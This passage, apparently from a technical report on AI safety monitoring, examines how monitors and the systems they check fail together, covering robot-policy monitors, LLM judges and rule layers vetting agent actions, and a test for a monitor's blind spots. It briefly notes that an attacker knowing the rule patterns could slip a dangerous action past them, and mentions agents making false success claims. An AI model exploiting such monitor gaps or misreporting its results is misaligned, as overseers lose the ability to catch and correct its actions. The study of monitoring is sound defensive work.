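Later work showed that the encoder often preserves the missing detail. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) compared CLIP with three VLMs that use CLIP's encoder without training it further. The table shows the share of image pairs that each model matched correctly with captions. The second column is for photographs that differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another.

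| Model | Pairs that CLIP confuses | Left or right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 14% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36% | 93% |
| Phi-3-V | 31% | 95% |
| LLaMA-3-V | 50% | 96% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

LLaVA-1.5 is above chance here but was below it in the 2024 test, probably because the scoring differed. It outperforms CLIP partly because it uses 576 embeddings for separate patches of the image, while CLIP compares images using a single summary vector. When Li, Koh and Du trained a version of LLaVA that received only the summary vector, its score on the left-or-right pairs fell from 69% to 9%. But patches alone don't explain the gap, because CLIP still scored below chance on these pairs when the researchers adapted it to use patch embeddings. They also credit information about each patch's position and the way the question gives more weight to relevant patches. AESOP's image detector relies on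 a single CLIP vector per scene, so it may miss differences that a VLM with the same encoder could detect.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often VLMs fail to use details they have encoded. They asked two 7-billion-parameter models about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, to check for evidence of the right answer. They estimated that this evidence was present in 84% of LLaVA's errors and 70% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 78% and 61%. Directing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had detected evidence of the right answer as when it had not.

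These figures may be somewhat high, since *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that probes can overstate how much a model's representation depends on the image. If they are roughly right, most such errors arise after the image encoder, so two models that share only an encoder could still catch many of each other's mistakes. Models that also share a language model would have more weaknesses in common. One possible shared weakness, described in *VLMs Need Words* (2026), is that VLMs use visual detail much better when they can attach a word to it. This could be a problem for monitors meant to catch hazards that nobody has named.

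### A robot and its monitor on the same backbone

A robot policy and its monitor can share a whole VLM, called the backbone. This could help the monitor, because a related model may represent the robot's situation more usefully. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of progress probe on the activations of four models. All the failures in the test came from the policy π0.5.

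| Model whose activations the probe used | Relation to the policy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | The policy itself | 0.93 |
| PaliGemma | The policy's backbone before robot training | 0.88 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Separate monitor | 0.81 |
| Robometer | Separate monitor | 0.61 |

The closer the model was to the policy, the better the probe worked. It worked best on the policy's own activations, which Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute to the policy's training on robot movements. PaliGemma had no robot training, yet its activations were more useful than those of Robometer, which was trained on robot videos. The test can't show whether PaliGemma did well because it is related to π0.5 or because its features are generally good. The test also understates what Robometer can do, because the fine-tuned version's own progress estimates scored 0.92.

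*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) also found useful signals inside π0.5. On 77 failures and 88 successes, a monitor using only the backbone's activations had an AUROC of 0.976 and raised false alarms in 1% of successes. Results on real robots were weaker. In a stove task, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. On other real-robot tests, backbone scores of 0.70 and 0.60 were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

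A model with useful activations may still be unable to describe its own weaknesses when asked. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared language models' predictions about their own behaviour with their predictions about a generic AI agent. The generic predictions matched the models' actual behaviour at least as well. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for the generic agent.

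A monitor that uses the policy's own signals can also miss a failure that looks familiar to the policy. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, points out that such signals measure how familiar or reliable an action looks to the policy. The survey proposes nine measures that developers should report about a checker, but none covers shared backbones or correlated errors.

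Models trained on the same data may fail in similar ways even when their designs differ. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), robot policies with different architectures had similar success rates and failed in similar ways on tasks that required common sense, such as finding a hidden object. All were fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of robot-arm recordings in which such situations are rare, and the researchers suspect this is the cause. But no policy succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task, so the difficulty of the tasks could explain much of the overlap.

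The DROID result compares policies with each other, and the tests of π0.5 involve only one policy. There seems to be no published test of whether a monitor misses more failures when it shares a backbone with the policy.

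## Choosing a second check that fails differently

Engineers dealt with shared mistakes long before foundation models existed. In the 1980s, some safety-critical machines ran two separately written programs for the same job. The flap controls of the Airbus A310, for instance, compared the two outputs and disconnected if they differed by too much. In a related method, N-version programming, several teams each write a program for the same job, and the system uses the majority answer. Both designs work well only if the programs rarely fail on the same input.

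In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without conferring. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Every version was right on more than 99% of these, and six never failed.

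But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 130. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Many of the students made the same mistakes. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one application, and that N-version programming may still help, though less than it would if programs failed independently.

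*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote from the original specification. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The overlap persisted across agents and programming languages, largely because many programs used the same wrong shortcut to find the smallest circle around three points.

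Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged 173 failures. The trios that still failed averaged 416 failed tests, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### Cases that are hard for every check

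Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs written separately can still fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails, the input is probably a hard one and the next program is more likely to fail too. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied this reasoning to checks that look for faults.

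Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that one check misses case *x*, and *b*(*x*) the chance that another check misses it. If nothing except the case itself links their misses, the share of cases that both miss is

$$P_{\text{joint}}=\mathbb{E}[a(X)\,b(X)]=p_1p_2+\operatorname{Cov}\big(a(X),b(X)\big)$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the overall miss rates. The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both checks, and negative when the hard cases for one are easy for the other. If *a* and *b* are identical, the covariance is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only when every case is equally hard.

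Suppose half of all hazards appear at night, and a camera-based monitor misses 18% of those and 2% of the daytime ones. The table pairs it with three invented second checks, each with the same overall miss rate of 10%.

| Second check | Misses at night | Misses by day | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hard cases as the camera monitor | 18% | 2% | 1.64% |
| Equally good at all hours | 10% | 10% | 1.00% |
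| Opposite hard cases | 2% | 18% | 0.36% |

The best second check here does better than an independent one would. Littlewood and colleagues think this is more likely for fault-finding methods, which can target different faults, than for separately written programs. Repeating the same method is always less effective than independence predicts, unless every fault is equally hard to find.

### Rules and judges on the same actions

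*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) tested checks that review an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, before they run. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One check was a rule layer, a list of 174 text patterns that uses no AI model. The other four were language model judges, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. Each check could answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", where "review" refers the action to a person. The figures below count "review" as a catch.

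| Pair | Individual miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Opus missed only 7 of the 75 dangerous actions that the rule layer missed, but 29 of the 59 that Haiku missed. To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate:

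$$n=\frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},\qquad g=\sqrt{p_1p_2}$$

Here *n* is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate *g*, that would all miss the same case as often as the two real layers do. The rate *g* is the geometric mean of the two real miss rates. For the rule layer and Opus, *g* is 0.119 and *n* is ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119, or about 2.1. For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 0.105 and *n* is ln 0.0518 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of an independent layer. This count differs from the number of effective votes, which describes how much averaging reduces a panel's error.

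The first count is imprecise because it rests on only seven joint misses, and its 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 2.5. The interval for the two judges runs from 1.2 to 1.5. In the other pairs, the count was again higher for the rule layer with a judge (1.80 to 2.13) than for two judges (1.21 to 1.57). Using a judge from another company made little difference. When Yang paired a DeepSeek model with each of the original judges, the counts were between 1.31 and 1.43.

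A count near 2 can also be misleading when one check is very weak. Yang tested a second set of rules, a blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the dangerous actions. Even if the blocklist caught none of the actions that Opus missed, the pair's count would be 1.87, because *g* would be so high. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible count for each pair, which is 1.06 for the rule layer and Opus and 1.00 for the two judges.

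### Why accuracy does not show what a check adds

Yang also measured what a check adds to a group of three judges by counting the dangerous actions that all three let through and the check caught. The table adds up the results for the four possible groups of three, so it can count the same action more than once.

| Added check | Its own miss rate | Extra catches if "review" is a miss | Extra catches if "review" is a catch |
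|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 | 21 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

The miss rates count "review" as a miss. The rule layer and the average judge were about equally accurate, but the rule layer added almost four times as many catches. The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but added no catches to the group, because the judges already caught the actions those rules newly blocked. A designer therefore needs to know how often a new check catches what the existing checks miss, which overall accuracy does not measure.

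The result also depends on what happens after a "review" verdict. GPT-5.5 returned that verdict for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a person stops all of those actions and 9.8% if nobody does. Counting "review" as a catch also shrinks the rule layer's lead over a fourth judge, with the rule layer adding 31 catches and the judge adding 21.

### When a different check is too weak

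Nobody in Yang's test was trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knew the 174 patterns could write a dangerous action that matched none of them, which would leave the judge as the only protection. The rule layer also had an advantage on most of the actions, because its developers had tuned it on one of the three collections and added rules after it failed on cases in another. It missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of those two collections, but 46 of 87 (52.9%) in the third, which covered less familiar subjects such as cloud accounts and software supply chains.

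At that rate, adding a weak check that works differently may help less than adding a second strong judge that makes similar errors. If the rule layer's misses were independent of a judge's, and the judge missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, the pair would miss 5.6%. The two Claude judges together missed 5.2%, even though their errors overlapped heavily. To help more than the second judge, the rule layer would have to catch more than about half of the first judge's misses.

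The near-independence may not hold elsewhere either. On another team's collection of risky scripts, every check missed most cases. Yang scored each pair of checks from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (independence). The rule layer paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, while two judges scored 0.11 to 0.19.

Yang could not determine why the judges failed together. The actions might be hard for any check, or language models might share a weakness that other kinds of check do not have. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess overlap, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted "review" verdicts. The rest does not prove a shared weakness, because the measure of difficulty may have been incomplete. The study also did not establish that the rule layer and the judges were independent. It detected no correlation between them on the combined data, but most intervals were too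 wide to rule out a moderate one.

### Ways to make the second check different

Designers have four main ways to get a second check that fails on different cases from the first, but each can still leave the two checks with something in common.

| Second check | What it may still share with the first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another family | Public training data, the same input and the same written policy | Running and updating another large model |
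| Rules or a statistical detector | The same input | Writing rules or collecting nominal data for each use |
| Another sensor or record | The same definition of failure | Hardware or system access, and calibration |
| A person | The first monitor's opinion, if the person sees it | Time, pay and attention |

A second check can catch failures the first one misses only if it can raise an alarm on its own, so the false alarms of both checks add up. Two checks with a false positive rate of 5% each could together flag up to 10% of harmless cases.

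**Using a model from another family** is often the easiest change, and the benefit seems real but limited. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and combined five programs at a time by majority vote. Groups from a single model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from two or more models achieved 44%. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, which is a concern for monitors because they need to work in unusual situations.

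Training data seemed to matter a lot in Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' comparison of image classifiers, so a designer who can find out what a model was trained on should give that more weight than the vendor's name.

The second check can be a different kind of detector, such as Yang's rule layer or Dubey's fixed rules for checking an agent's totals and tool calls. Statistical detectors can also help, as they did when Feng and colleagues added them to guard models and when Sentinel paired one with a VLM.

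Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that fixed rules and exact tests do not share a language model's expectations, so their weakness is limited coverage. This is a serious weakness for semantic anomalies because an engineer could easily write a rule about traffic lights on trucks, but probably only after a car had encountered such a truck. Rules are better suited to known, checkable failures, which leaves unforeseen ones to a model with broad knowledge.

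The second check can use a different sensor or source of evidence. Two monitors that use the same camera will both fail if the lens is dirty or the hazard is out of view, even if they work differently. A force sensor does not depend on the camera's view. Similarly, a monitor for a customer-service agent could look up a payment record.

The evidence here is mostly indirect, such as the low rate of false success claims in Advani's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. None of the robot studies described earlier measured how many of a camera-based monitor's misses another sensor would catch, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The extra cost is also hard to avoid, because every robot needs the sensor and the sensor can break.

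Knight and Leveson's students show that people make the same mistakes as each other, but human reviewers can still be useful if their mistakes differ from the machine's. Ghanem argues that this difference is easy to lose, citing a study in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Another study he cites found that people relied on AI less when they had to form their own judgement before seeing its answer. Ghanem's article contains no new experiment, but it supports having reviewers record their verdicts before they see the monitor's.

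People are also slow and expensive. They cannot carefully judge hundreds of alerts an hour or stop a car within a second or two. They are better suited to reviewing actions that can wait and a random sample of the cases that no monitor flagged.

None of these changes helps with a gap in the instructions. If a written policy omits a kind of harm, two very different checks that follow it will both let that harm through. Ghanem therefore wants a person to be responsible for deciding what the checks should look for.

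### Testing a monitor on the system's own failures

Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap between two models with a ratio. Applied to a monitor, it is the miss rate on the monitored system's own failures divided by the miss rate on failures from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 suggests that the two models' errors are unrelated, and a higher ratio means that the monitor is worse at catching this system's failures than others. The test has five steps:

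1. Run the system on realistic and staged hazards, and collect the cases it gets wrong. People or exact tests must identify these failures without using the monitor's alarms, because a collection built from alarms would leave out every miss.
2. Run the monitor on those cases at the threshold it will have in use, and count its misses.
3. Measure its general miss rate on similar kinds of failure that did not come from this system.
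4. Divide the first miss rate by the second, and calculate intervals for both rates and the ratio.
5. Repeat the test after every update to either model.

Suppose a team tests a VLM that monitors a warehouse robot. The invented counts below compare the robot's own failures with those of other robots.

| Source of the failures | Failures | Missed by the monitor | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
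| This robot | 80 | 24 | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Other robots | 400 | 40 | 10% | 7% to 13% |

The ratio is 3. An approximate 95% interval for it is

$$3\times\exp\!\left(\pm1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{24}-\tfrac{1}{80}+\tfrac{1}{40}-\tfrac{1}{400}}\right)$$

which runs from 1.9 to 4.7. The whole interval is above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A team that relied on the general miss rate would expect 8 of the 80 failures to go undetected, when the real number is 24.

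The robot's failures may simply be hard to detect. The team can test this by running an unrelated monitor on both sets of failures. If its miss rate also triples, difficulty is the more likely explanation, and changing to another VLM may not help much. If its miss rate is about the same on both sets, the first monitor probably has a weakness that a different one could cover.

The team can then try possible second checks on the 24 failures that the first monitor missed. Suppose another company's VLM has a general miss rate of 8% but catches only 6 of these 24, while a rule based on a force sensor has a general miss rate of 45% but catches 14. Adding the VLM would leave 18 of the 80 failures undetected and adding the force sensor rule would leave 10, so the force sensor rule adds more protection despite its higher general miss rate. Because 24 failures is a small sample, the team should confirm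 the result on new failures. It should also compare the two checks' false alarms.

This kind of test cannot prove that joint failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Even if two checks never both miss the same case in 560 dangerous cases, their true joint miss rate could be about 0.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million dangerous cases without a joint miss.

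The results also apply only to the versions the team tested, and a model can change without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the service used Opus 4.8 for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was the model name Yang had recorded for each call. A team should therefore log which version produced each verdict.

An update that improves the robot can raise its monitor's miss rate. Suppose new software cuts the robot's failures on the same hazards from 80 to 40, and the number the monitor misses falls from 24 to 18. The miss rate rises from 30% to 45%, with an interval of 29% to 62% for the new rate. The increase could be chance, since this interval overlaps the earlier one. But undetected failures have fallen by only six, because the monitor already caught most of the failures that the update removed.
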